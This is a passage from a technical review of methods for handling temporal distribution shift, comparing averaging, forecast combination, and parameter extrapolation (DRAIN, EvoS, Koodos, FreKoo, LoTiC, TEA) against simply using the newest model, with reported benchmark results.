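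This error includes both bias and variance, so the method does not assume that all classifiers have equal variance. A classifier from a badly labelled chunk gets less weight even if the chunk is recent. TEA's distances do not directly measure how noisy an expert is. However, Wang and colleagues measure errors on the newest data and have to assume that errors on future data will be similar, and their ensemble has to run several models instead of one.

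Wang and colleagues prove that their ensemble has a lower error than a single model trained on the same chunks. But they count all error as variance and assume that different classifiers' errors are independent. Under steady drift, old classifiers tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the proof leaves out the main danger of averaging them. Wang and colleagues do note that the ensemble can do worse than a model trained on fewer, more recent chunks.

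Their experiments with artificial data show the trade-off clearly. The correct boundary between two classes kept moving, and 5% of the labels were wrong. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Classifier | Examples per chunk | Newest chunk only | One model on 8 chunks | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 4 | Ensemble of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 250 | 18.76 | 16.76 | 18.37 | 14.02 | 12.19 |
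| Decision tree | 1,000 | 16.00 | 14.68 | 15.62 | 11.82 | 10.54 |
| Naive Bayes | 250 | 8.09 | 8.70 | 7.48 | 7.35 | 7.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 7.02 | 10.53 | 6.84 | 6.98 | 7.35 |

Decision trees have high variance, and an ensemble of eight cut their error by about a third. Naive Bayes has much less variance for averaging to remove. With 1,000 examples per chunk, its best ensemble had only two members, and an ensemble of eight did worse than the newest classifier alone. With 250 examples per chunk, its best ensemble had four members, as one would expect, since smaller chunks make each classifier noisier.

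More recent work merges the models' parameters. For example, *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024) presents a framework for choosing which saved models to start each new model from and which to merge for deployment.

### Averaging over training windows

Economists have a related method for when they don't know how much past data to use. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick (2011) fit the same model to several windows that all end at the present but start at different dates, then average the forecasts with equal weights.

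The newest data still count most, because they are in every window. If the clinic averages the means of its last one, two, three, four and five periods, the weights on the five estimates are 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, from newest to oldest. The squared bias is $4v^2$ and the variance is 1.23, almost the same as for TEA's weights with $r = 1$. This method does not require forecasting where the next model will be.

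Pesaran and Pick analyse sudden breaks instead of steady drift. Suppose the noise has variance 1, and the mean shifts by one standard deviation of the noise just before the last ten of 100 observations. A forecast from all 100 has an expected squared error of 1.82, including the noise in the new observation. Averaging the forecasts from all windows of at least five observations lowers the error to 1.51. If there is no break, averaging raises the error by only 0.008.

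A forecaster who knew the date of the break could use only the last ten observations and get an error of 1.10. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the date from the same noisy data. In simulations that used a statistical test to detect the break, averaging did better than using only the data after the detected break when the shift was up to 0.75 standard deviations, but worse when it was one standard deviation.

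Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices. Averaging forecasts over windows within the last three years gave a typical error 3.2% lower than using only the data since the last detected break. But a single window of 85 weeks did equally well, and using all past data was only about 0.2% worse. The averaged forecasts were not significantly better than forecasts from all past data for any index.

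## Predicting a future model from past ones

Steady drift biases every past model. Extrapolating from these models can remove that bias, but it increases variance and makes the error larger if the trend stops. The clinic's estimate is a single number, so that number is all one can extrapolate. With a neural network, one can extrapolate the output, all the parameters, the final layer, the statistics of the internal features, or a few numbers that adjust an otherwise fixed network.

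### Time as an input

A simple way to make a model depend on time is to add the date as an input. A single network $F(x,t)$ then covers all periods, and setting $t=6$ gives a forecast for period 6. But ordinary training does not constrain the network's output after the last training period. For example, a network could learn a staircase that is flat around each of the clinic's five periods and rises in between. It would be right in all five periods but predict no rise after the fifth.

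In 2021, Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, in *Training for the Future*, proposed gradient interpolation, which penalises such staircases. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\ell\big(F(x,t),\,y\big) + \lambda \max_{|\delta|<\Delta}\ \ell\Big(F(x,t-\delta)+\delta\,\frac{\partial F(x,t-\delta)}{\partial t},\ y\Big).$$

The second term takes the network's output at a nearby time $t-\delta$, extends it to time $t along its slope, and compares the result with the correct label. Training uses the shift $\delta$, up to a limit $\Delta$, that gives the largest error. If waits rise by 1 minute per period, extending the staircase from period 4 to period 5 gives a prediction 1 minute too low. A network whose output rises steadily does not have this error.

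Nasery and colleagues show the effect in an artificial problem with training data from periods 0, 1 and 2 and test data from period 3. One yes-or-no feature agrees with the label 60% of the time in period 0, rising by 10 percentage points each period. A second feature always agrees 60% of the time. Each of the others agrees 99% of the time in one period and is useless in the rest. A time-dependent model trained in the ordinary way relied on these short-lived features, and its accuracy fell from 99% in training to 49.5% in period 3. Gradient interpolation scored 70.9%. A simple penalty on any change over time scored 47.4%, because it also suppressed the useful trend. A rule based only on the first feature would be right 90% of the time in period 3, so gradient interpolation captured only part of the trend.

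Much of the method's gain on other data comes from the time input. The network receives the date and also uses it to adjust its activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. On a classification task with two rotating crescents, these changes alone cut the error rate from 22.4% to 4.1%, and adding the gradient interpolation loss cut it to 3.5%. On electricity data, the same changes cut the error rate from 23.0% to 18.5%, and adding the loss cut it to 16.9%. But on M5-House, a large regression dataset, the time input alone raised the mean absolute error from 0.24 to 0.29. Fine-tuning the time-aware network on each period in turn lowered the error to 0.07, and gradient interpolation lowered it to 0.05.

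### Generating all the parameters

DRAIN, the method in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, produces a separate set of parameters for each period. It uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. For each training period, DRAIN does the following:

1. The recurrent network takes in a compressed version of the previous period's parameters and produces a short vector.
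2. A second network, the decoder, expands this vector into a full set of parameters for the current period.
3. The resulting model makes predictions on the current period's data, and its errors are used to train the recurrent network and the decoder.

After the last training period, DRAIN runs its recurrent network one more step to produce the parameters for the next period. It also adds a multiple of the parameters from several preceding periods to each new set. Without this addition, the error rate on rotated digits rose from 7.5% to 10.3%, and the mean absolute error on house prices rose from 9.3 to 9.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on each period in turn scored 10.1% and 9.7, so the recurrent network alone gave no advantage over fine-tuning on these two tasks.

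*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* includes a theorem that DRAIN's predictions have less variance than those of sequential fine-tuning or pooled training. The variance in the theorem is the spread of a Bayesian forecast given one set of training data, so the result is consistent with extrapolation adding variance across repeated samples. The methods can rank in the opposite order on variance across repeated samples, as they did at the clinic.

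DRAIN's decoder also takes a lot of memory and compute, because its size grows in proportion to the number of parameters it generates. If the decoder's last hidden layer has 100 units, generating a model with one million parameters takes about 100 million decoder weights.

### Forecasting only part of the model

One way to reduce this cost is to forecast only the final layer and keep the rest of the network as it is. Xie, Li and colleagues used DRAIN this way in *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift*, for networks too large for the full method. W-Diff also forecasts only the final layer.

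Xie and colleagues' own method, EvoS, forecasts even less, only the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature. It stores these values for every past period, and an attention network predicts them for the next one. EvoS subtracts the predicted mean from each feature and divides by the predicted standard deviation, so the classifier always receives features on the same scale. Suppose a feature's mean was 2, 3 and 4 in the last three periods, with a standard deviation of 1. If EvoS predicts a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation, a value of 5.5 becomes 0.5. Using the latest mean, 4, would have given 1.5.

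This correction suits input shift, but it cannot account for a change in the relation between the standardised features and the labels. It could also do harm when the mix of classes changes. If more headlines are about politics, the mean of a feature that indicates politics rises, and subtracting that rise removes useful information.

EvoS also trains the network to make features from different periods hard to tell apart. Without this part of the training, its accuracy on the Yearbook portraits fell from 95.5% to 94.3%, slightly below the 94.7% of sequential fine-tuning. Forecasting the statistics alone therefore did not produce the gain on this dataset.

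In *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization*, Hosseini, Zhai and colleagues (2023) train a network on all past periods, then freeze it and learn one prompt per period. A prompt here is a vector of learned numbers that the network receives along with each input. A small transformer forecasts the next period's prompt from the past ones. An additional prompt, shared by all periods, carries general information.

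In a test on the returns of 14 cryptocurrencies, with 36 months of training data, this method had 94,000 parameters and took 12 minutes to train. The most accurate version of DRAIN had 254 million and took 47 minutes. The two methods had nearly equal errors in each of three later months.

### Continuous paths in a compressed space

DRAIN moves forward one step at a time, which is awkward when periods are unevenly spaced. Koodos, from *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024), compresses each period's parameters into a shorter vector, models how this vector changes in continuous time, and converts the vector predicted for any future time back into parameters.

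Koodos uses Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system through quantities that follow a linear rule. For example, squaring a positive number at every step is a nonlinear rule, but the number's logarithm doubles each time, which is a linear rule. Zeng and colleagues apply the same theory to features of the data instead of model parameters. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) objects that DRAIN and Koodos predict weights without revealing the rule that governs how they change. That makes it harder to judge whether a predicted trend is plausible.

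Yu and colleagues treat each trained model as a noisy observation of a smooth path. Their earlier method, FreKoo, splits the sequence of past parameters into waves of different frequencies. It extends only the strongest waves, up to a preset share of the total, and penalizes rapid changes in the rest. Leaving out weak waves reduces variance, but it adds bias if one of them is a real pattern. The filter also removes only some of the noise, because sampling errors affect slow waves as well as fast ones.

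FreKoo++ (2026) handles irregular dates and learns a weight for each component instead of using a preset cut-off. Each component can grow or shrink at a constant rate while it oscillates, for example with a yearly cycle. A small error in the rate has a larger effect on more distant forecasts. If the estimated growth rate is too high by 0.05 per period, the forecast component is about 5% too large after one period, 28% after five and 65% after ten. Yu and colleagues derive bounds on how such errors accumulate, and report state-of-the-art results for both regular and irregular periods.

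### A small core that changes with time

LoTiC, from *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, works with LoRA adapters, each the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. If each period had its own adapter, two adapters could make similar changes with very different matrices, and there would be no clear path to extend. LoTiC therefore uses the same $B$ and $A$ for all periods and puts a small square matrix between them:

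$$\Delta W_t = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t = \exp(tC).$$

Here $\Delta W_t$ is the change to the original weights, $\exp$ is the matrix exponential, and $C$ is a learned matrix that determines how the core $F_t$ evolves. A core of this form can rotate by a fixed angle each period, or grow or shrink by a constant factor. LoTiC forecasts by putting a later date into the formula.

In the experiments, the core is an 8-by-8 matrix, with 64 parameters for each adapted weight matrix. This adds 6,144 parameters to the 4.7 million in the adapter for LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and 1,152 to the 225,000 in the adapter for the much smaller DistilBERT. Applied to the same adapter, DRAIN has 116 million trainable parameters, Koodos 466 million and FreKoo 697 million. In this comparison, training took 10 seconds for ERM, 82 for LoTiC, 150 for FreKoo, 165 for DRAIN and 580 for Koodos.

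An ablation on Yearbook supports the decision to let only the core change. With fixed $B$ and $A$ and no core, the error rate was 13.8%. Adding the core reduced it to 9.3%. Letting $B$ change over time instead raised it to 33.3%, and letting $A$ change raised it to 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Other forms of the core did worse, with error rates of 12.9% for a recurrent network and 11.5% for a general function of time.

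### Results on artificial rotations

Rotating data change in a known and perfectly regular way, so they test whether a method can extrapolate a trend that continues. The table shows error rates (%) on the next angle, from the papers on gradient interpolation, DRAIN and prompts.

| Method | Rotating crescents | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| Newest period only | 14.9 | 17.2 |
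| Sequential fine-tuning | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| Gradient interpolation | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| DRAIN | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Forecast prompts | 8.1 | not tested |

Extrapolation helps a great deal here, as expected when the drift is fast and steady. The differences between gradient interpolation and DRAIN are well within the spread between runs.

The advantage was much smaller when Xie and colleagues tested rotated digits with a different set-up. At the next angle, ERM misclassified only 1.9% of digits, which left little bias to remove, and gradient interpolation misclassified 2.2%. Over three later angles, the average error was 7.2% for sequential fine-tuning, 6.9% for DRAIN and 6.2% for EvoS.

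*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* uses a harder test, with five unseen periods instead of one. Each period has only 200 examples, rotated 18 degrees further than those in the period before. The methods train on 15 periods (0 to 252 degrees) and predict the next five (270 to 342 degrees).

On the crescents, with DistilBERT as the fixed network, LoTiC had an error rate of 0.6%, compared with 11.8% for FreKoo, 11.9% for Koodos, 21.4% for DRAIN and 25.9% for forecast prompts. Koodos was accurate one period ahead, but its boundary between the classes then stopped rotating, while LoTiC's kept rotating through all five periods. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, LoTiC had an error rate of 0.9%, compared with 12.7% for a model trained only on the newest period. FreKoo, Koodos and DRAIN ran out of memory with this larger network on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

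On rotated digits, using the pretrained image network DINOv2, LoTiC had an error rate of 8.6%, compared with 18.7% for TEA, 20.0% for ERM and 45.9% for a model trained only on the newest period. That last model was trained on only 200 images, so it probably has high variance, which would explain its error rate.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. A matrix exponential can represent steady rotation exactly, so LoTiC's core may suit rotating data unusually well. Also, the last test period, at 342 degrees, is only 18 degrees short of a full turn back to the first training period, so the latest test data resemble some of the oldest training data. This should help any method that trains on all periods.

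### Results on real data

Results on real data are less consistent. In the next table, the first two rows show error rates in per cent and the last two show mean absolute errors, all for a single later period. The prompt methods use a transformer, and the column before them shows the same transformer with ordinary training.

| Data | ERM | Gradient interpolation | DRAIN | Transformer, ERM | Prompts without drift | Forecast prompts |
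|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 22.5 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| News popularity | 33.8 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| House prices | 11.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Appliance energy use | 10.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

DRAIN clearly beats ERM on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, news popularity, its error rate is 4.5 percentage points higher than ERM's. This may be because the dataset has little drift, so extrapolation has hardly any bias to remove but can still add variance.

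Forecast prompts have the lowest error in every row, but forecasting explains only a small part of their improvement over the transformer. Hosseini and colleagues also tested ATTEMPT, a prompt method that does not model drift. On electricity demand, forecast prompts improved on the transformer by 11.9 percentage points and ATTEMPT improved on it by 10.2. On appliance energy use, even the transformer with ordinary training did better than DRAIN.

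Xie and colleagues compared the methods with sequential fine-tuning on four Wild-Time datasets. The table shows average accuracy on later periods, in per cent.

| Test set | Sequential fine-tuning | DRAIN | EvoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| FMoW | 54.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| HuffPost | 72.0 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| arXiv | 52.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 |

Compared with sequential fine-tuning, DRAIN gained about one point on FMoW and nothing on the other three datasets, though only the Yearbook test used its full version. EvoS beat sequential fine-tuning on all four, but by less than a point each time. Gradient interpolation did better than all three of these methods on Yearbook. On the other datasets it scored lower than sequential fine-tuning, but Xie and colleagues had to leave out its special loss there because the loss needed too much memory.

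LoTiC performed best in nearly all its tests on real data. On Yearbook, its error rate was 9.3%, compared with 11.7% for the next-best method, and it fell to 6.1% with a larger image network. On arXiv titles, with the language model Qwen3, its error rate was 48.4%, 2.7 percentage points below TEA's.

With the 8-billion-parameter network, however, the contrast between artificial and real data is striking. The table shows error rates in per cent.

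| Data, with LLaMA-3 | ERM | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating crescents | 21.8 | 17.3 | 0.9 |
| HuffPost | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| arXiv | 43.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The difference on HuffPost is within the spread between runs, and sequential fine-tuning scored 41.8% on arXiv, better than LoTiC. LoTiC had a clearer advantage at writing the next sentence of a news article. Its score for overlap with the real sentence was 14.3, compared with 12.2 for ERM.

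The comparison may be unfair to older methods. DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo were designed to predict all the parameters of small networks, but here they were used to predict adapters for much larger ones.

### Why parameter paths are hard to extend

Different parameters can produce the same function, so the parameters are not identifiable from the data, and a path through past parameters is partly arbitrary. Suppose the correct slope for the earlier model $g(x)=uvx$ is 2, 3 and 4 in three successive periods. If training gives $(u,v)=(1,2)$ in the first period and $(1,3)$ in the second, extending the parameters gives $(1,4)$, which is correct. But training could just as well give $(3,1)$ in the second period. Extending the parameters then gives $(5,0)$ and a slope of zero, even though both past models had the correct slope.

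Larger networks have many more such alternatives. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the predictions. Training can also end at different parameter values that fit the data about equally well.

Madaan and colleagues isolated this problem in a simulation. The inputs came from the same normal distribution in every period. The label was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the true weights followed a cubic curve over time. They trained a linear regression and a small neural network in each period, then extrapolated the parameters of both models from their recent rate of change. A second version also used the change in that rate.

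For linear regression, the extrapolated parameters closely matched the true ones, and the predictions for the next period were accurate. For the neural network, the extrapolated parameters diverged in size from those of a network trained on the later period, and the predictions were much worse. Yet both kinds of model were equally accurate when trained directly on the later period. The neural network could therefore learn the right function in each period, but its parameters did not change between periods in a way that could be extrapolated reliably.

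The simulation favours linear regression because the true relation is linear and changes smoothly. With real data, a linear model might have parameters that are easy to extrapolate but a large bias because it leaves out nonlinear patterns.

Starting each period's training from the previous model helps by keeping successive parameters close together. Madaan and colleagues found that parameters trained this way followed smooth paths when projected onto a few dimensions, whereas those of separately trained models were scattered. LoTiC's shared matrices serve a similar purpose. Another option is to extrapolate the predictions instead of the parameters. In the simulation, the correct answer for any fixed input follows a smooth curve over time, whichever parameters produce it. Gradient interpolation uses this idea by having one network cover all periods and requiring its output, rather than its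 parameters, to follow a trend.

Even when the parameters are identifiable, a short history limits how much one can learn about a trend. Many public datasets have only yearly periods, so a decade provides ten points. Madaan and colleagues argue that the number of points needed to follow a nonlinear path can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Compressing the parameters reduces the number of dimensions, but the compression has to be learned from the same few points.

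Hosseini and colleagues varied the number of training periods on an artificial time series. Using 49 periods instead of 4 reduced the error of forecast prompts by 43%, but it also reduced the error of the transformer with ordinary training by 49%. The improvement therefore probably came mostly from more data, not from a clearer trend.

Forecasts also get noisier the further ahead they predict. Each of the clinic's estimates has a variance of 4, and the table shows the variance of several forecasts made from them, assuming the estimates' errors are independent.

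| Forecast | 1 period ahead | 3 periods ahead | 5 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest estimate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Line fitted to five estimates | 4.4 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Line through the last two | 20 | 100 | 244 |
| Quadratic curve through the last three | 76 | 1,444 | 7,564 |

A curve can follow a trend that speeds up or slows down, but it greatly magnifies the noise. Positively correlated errors would reduce these variances, as they did for two models. A longer history also reduces them if the same trend holds throughout.

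Errors in the estimated trend also accumulate. If a method estimates a rotation of 20 degrees per period when the true figure is 18, it is 2 degrees off after one period and 10 degrees off after five. Nasery and colleagues designed gradient interpolation only for the near future, for organisations that retrain their models regularly.

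## Tests of the newest model against averages and extrapolations

Anyone who can average or extrapolate past models can also use the newest one unchanged. Madaan and colleagues tested whether any combination of past parameters does better on later data than the newest model alone. In their main tests, they trained the models and chose the settings without using future data.

### A chain of models

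For news articles, the researchers used two versions of T5, a family of pretrained language models, with 70 million and 770 million parameters. They updated each version monthly from 2012 to 2016, continuing from the previous month's parameters and training only on the new month's articles. They then tested every monthly model on articles from the following 12 months. The two tasks were predicting text, with about 7.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per month, and summarising articles.

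They trained smaller networks in the same way on yearly data from Wild-Time. The tests covered the next ten years for Yearbook, six for arXiv and FMoW, and three for HuffPost.

Besides the newest parameters, $\theta_t$, they tried three ways of using the saved models:

- a simple average of all the saved parameters
- the newest parameters multiplied by a number slightly below 1, which shrinks them towards zero
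- linear extrapolation, $\theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$.

A step of $\alpha = 1$ repeats the last change in full, and a step of zero gives the newest model. A negative step moves back towards the previous model. The comparison also included ERM on all the data so far and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which trains a chain of models but penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier data.

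The table shows average accuracy on later Wild-Time data, in per cent.

| Test set | Newest | Shrunk | Average | Extrapolated | ERM | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 92.64 | 92.62 | 87.34 | 81.83 | 92.10 | 92.82 |
| HuffPost | 70.59 | 70.60 | 68.84 | 66.27 | 69.37 | 70.07 |
| arXiv | 47.34 | 47.34 | 41.10 | 40.72 | 42.81 | 43.19 |
| FMoW | 32.27 | 32.27 | 28.57 | 12.51 | 32.76 | 18.03 |

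The newest model beat the average by 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points and extrapolation by 4.3 to 19.8. It also beat both in the worst test year. Extrapolation's worst-year score on FMoW is 14.70%, which is higher than its average across test years, so one of the two figures must be wrong. EWC did slightly better than the newest model on Yearbook, and ERM did slightly better on FMoW, but both differences are within the spread between runs.

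On the news tasks, averaging and extrapolation generally increased perplexity, while shrinking often reduced it slightly. In a version of the summarisation test with yearly updates, the small T5's perplexity over the next two years averaged 7.58 with the newest parameters, 7.56 after shrinking and 9.27 after extrapolation.

Madaan and colleagues also tried to improve the extrapolation by learning one typical change from the whole history, with a penalty on large changes. In another version, the size of the change grew with the distance to the target. Plain and modified extrapolation had almost the same perplexities, 6.05 to 6.09 on one measure and 13.06 to 13.07 on the other, and the newest model still did better.

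### Short and negative steps

For summarisation, Madaan and colleagues also used validation data from later months to find which step would have been best. It was often below 1 and sometimes negative. In other tests they searched only between −1 and 1. If the same limits applied here, they could not have found a step above 1, so the negative values are stronger evidence against extrapolation than the positive values below 1.

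In the clinic example, such steps can be best even when the trend is perfectly steady. The chained prediction starts with the first estimate and moves halfway towards each new one. A full extrapolation step repeats the last half-move, so it lands on the newest estimate. This removes the chain's lag but brings back the full variance of a single-period estimate.

For a target in period 6, the best step is −0.39 when waits rise by 0.25 minutes per period, 0.52 when they rise by 1 minute, and 1.36 when they rise by 2 minutes. When drift is slow, the last change in the prediction is mostly noise, so the best step is negative, which undoes part of that change. Negative steps in the news experiment could therefore mean that a month of drift was small compared with the noise in a month of training.

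Extrapolating parameters can work when the data stay the same. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the path between two checkpoints from a single training run, in which a language model practises on problems with checkable answers. Moderate extrapolation improved the model's results on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, but going further made them worse because errors in the estimated direction grew. That path follows training progress on one task, while the path through a chain of monthly models also reflects changes in the news and random variation in each month's sample.

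### Shrinking as a trade of bias for variance

The shrinking factor was 0.957 for the small T5 and 0.988 for the large one. Madaan and colleagues attribute the benefit to correcting overconfidence. Updating the model month after month increased the overall size of its parameters, which stayed flat when each month's training started from the original T5. Larger parameters can make a network's predictions more extreme.

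Suppose a model choosing between two words gives one of them a probability of 98%. That word was correct 98% of the time in the training period but is correct only 90% of the time later. The model's average log loss is then 0.098 in the training period and 0.409 later. Giving the word 95% instead would raise the training-period loss by 0.012, to 0.110, but lower the later loss by 0.063, to 0.346.

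The yearly results fit this explanation. In the second year after training, perplexity was 7.66 for the newest model and 7.59 for the shrunken one. Combined with the two-year averages, these figures imply first-year perplexities of about 7.50 and 7.54, respectively. Shrinking therefore seems to have done slight harm in the first year and helped only in the second.

One can also interpret shrinking as a trade of bias for variance, although Madaan and colleagues measured neither. The shrunken model is a weighted average of the newest model and a model with all parameters set to zero, whose predictions are the same after every training run. In a linear model, multiplying the parameters by 0.957 lowers the variance of the predictions by 8.4% and moves their mean 4.3% of the way to zero.

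Whether shrinking towards zero helps depends on how good a guess zero is. If the clinic's newest estimate averages 30 minutes, shrinking lowers its variance from 4 to 3.66 but makes the prediction 1.3 minutes shorter, which adds more error than it removes. Setting all of a language model's parameters to zero would give every word the same probability, which is a poor prediction, but shrinking them slightly mainly makes the model's predictions less confident.

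This may be why shrinking made no difference on Wild-Time. If shrinking makes all of a classifier's probabilities less extreme without changing their order, accuracy stays the same. The shrunken models' scores are also so close to the newest model's that the chosen shrinkage factors were probably almost 1.

Two simple tests could check these interpretations. The first is to divide the newest model's output scores by a constant greater than 1, which lowers its confidence without changing its parameters. If this reduces perplexity as much as shrinking does, overconfidence is enough to explain the benefit of shrinking. The second is to repeat the training on different samples, which would show whether shrinking also reduces variance, and by how much.

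### Why averaging helped in one study and hurt in another

Liu and colleagues found that averaging temporal experts improves accuracy, while Madaan and colleagues found that averaging past models reduces it. Both used Yearbook, HuffPost, arXiv and FMoW, so the datasets alone cannot account for the opposite results.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In their main results, Liu and colleagues compared TEA with nine other methods, but not with the newest expert alone. Their ablations allow that comparison on the four shared datasets, where the newest expert had a mean accuracy of 70.5%, an equal average of all experts 70.3%, and full TEA 71.4%. Equal averaging therefore did not help on these datasets in either study, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points for the temporal experts, compared with several points for the chained models.

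The models in the two studies were also trained differently. In the chain, the oldest model was trained only on the first period. It is out of date and may also be undertrained, because it has had only one round of updates. The temporal experts all start from a base model trained on every period, so even the oldest expert has learned from recent data.

The clinic example shows how much this matters by comparing two sets of models. The first contains the five successive versions of the chained prediction. For the second, the base is the mean of all five periods, and each of the five experts is halfway between the base and one period's estimate. (TEA fine-tunes its experts in sequence, but separate experts keep the example simple.) The table shows the expected squared error for period 6.

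| Models | Prediction | Error, $v=0.25$ | Error, $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Newest | 1.58 | 5.10 |
| Chain | Average of all five | 1.81 | 14.04 |
| Experts from a pooled base | Newest | 1.85 | 5.60 |
| Experts from a pooled base | Average of all five | 1.36 | 9.80 |

When drift is slow, averaging increases the chain's error by 15% but reduces the experts' error by 26%, on the same data with the same drift. Every model in the chain inherits something from the first period, so that period has 39% of the weight in the chain's average, compared with 20% for each period in the experts' average. Averaging also removes only about a quarter of the variance of the chain's newest model, compared with half for the newest expert, because the chain's newest model already combines several periods.

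When drift is faster, averaging hurts both sets of models. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* tests faster drift with rotating crescents. With the language model Qwen3, TEA mislabelled 25.6% of later examples despite using a pooled base and forecast weights, compared with 13.7% for a model trained only on the newest period.

Averaging neural networks also requires their parameters to be close together. Liu and colleagues warn that simply sampling models during sequential training fails because each new period brings both drift and new examples, which move the parameters too far. Madaan and colleagues found that neighbouring models in their chain stayed close, but the first and last models in a long chain can still be far apart.

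TEA also gives most of the weight to experts near its forecast, whereas a simple average of the Yearbook chain gives a model from the 1930s as much influence as the newest one. TEA's weighting raised accuracy on the four shared datasets by 1.1 points compared with equal weights. This gain is smaller than the loss from averaging in any of the four chains, so the weights probably explain only part of the difference.

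Finally, Liu and colleagues could use data from past periods, while Madaan and colleagues could use only the current period's data for each update. The test by Madaan and colleagues is therefore closer to the situation of someone who has kept old models but not old data.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out how much each difference matters, one could train three sets of models with the same network, the same data and the same number of training steps:

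1. a chain that starts from the original parameters and sees one period at a time
2. a chain that starts from a base trained on all periods so far
3. temporal experts fine-tuned from that base in TEA's order.

Each set would then need three kinds of weights: equal, falling with age, and forecast by TEA. The tests should roll forward through time, with a new base at each step to keep later data out of training. Another version of the ordinary chain could mix stored examples from earlier periods into each update, to test the effect of access to old data without a pooled base.

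Each combination should be compared mainly with the newest model from the same set. Averaging the models' predictions would also help. If averaged predictions do well and averaged parameters do badly, the parameters are too far apart. If both do badly, the old models' bias is the more likely cause. If the loss disappears in the chain that starts from a pooled base, the base matters more than the order of fine-tuning.

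The experiment could start with Yearbook, where training is quick. The whole experiment would need several seeds, because some of the differences between the methods are below one percentage point.

### How quickly different kinds of text become outdated

Earlier studies of language models help explain why the newest model is such a strong baseline. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained models with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. They trained comparison models on the same amount of text, including some from the test years. The outdated models had a higher perplexity than the comparison models, by 6.3% on one news collection, 16.0% on another and 7.9% on scientific abstracts.

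The gap grew with the time between the training and test data. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity but became outdated just as quickly. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data was better than the larger one trained without it. The models became outdated faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

Much of the difficulty came from new words, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. On one news collection, perplexity was about 110 for emerging words and 22 for all words. For emerging words, perplexity fell from 695 at the first appearance in an article to 76 at the second, when the first was in the model's input. A model can therefore handle some changes by copying from its input, without any change to its parameters.

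*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss of performance on eight tasks, using training sets of equal size for each period within a task. Each additional period between training and testing lowered performance by an average of 0.26 points for predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and 7.72 points for recognising a US politician's party from a tweet. The loss was only 0.96 points per period for classifying names in tweets as people, places or organisations, so the speed of drift depends on the task as well as on the source of the text.

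More recent unlabelled text helped little on the party task. A model trained on labelled data from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Additional pretraining on tweets from 2020 raised this to 50.8, while training on labelled data from 2020 gave 78.0. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true. Learning new vocabulary from unlabelled text is not enough if the relation between words and parties has also changed.

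### Time vectors and merging over time

In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned the same pretrained T5 separately on each year or month, then subtracted the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones to get what they call a time vector. Vectors from neighbouring periods pointed in similar directions, and two models with similar vectors tended to perform similarly on each other's periods.

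Monthly models also showed a seasonal pattern. On a given test month, a model trained on that month had 4.4% lower perplexity than the average model. Models from the same calendar month in other years were almost exactly average, and models from other months had perplexity 0.8% above average. The newest monthly model may therefore do slightly worse next December than a model from last December.

Averaging two models' parameters worked well for years between their training years. On the party task, models from the first and last years had average F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.689 and 0.697 on the years in between. An equal average of their parameters scored 0.777, compared with 0.834 for models trained on the test years themselves. The two models' biases often have opposite signs for a year between them, so averaging partly cancels them, but steady drift gives the biases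 the same sign for a year after both, so averaging doesn't cancel them.

An average of all the yearly models did much worse. The table compares models by their average performance across all years, including the training years.

| Model | Perplexity on news (lower is better) | F1 on party (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single year | 34.45 | 0.710 |
| Equal average of all years | 34.70 | 0.608 |
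| One model trained on all years | 29.17 | 0.785 |

These models started from the same pretrained model, but it had not been trained on task data from every period. Sharing a starting point is therefore not enough to make averaging work. This makes it more likely that Liu and colleagues got their results because their base model was trained on the task with data pooled across periods.

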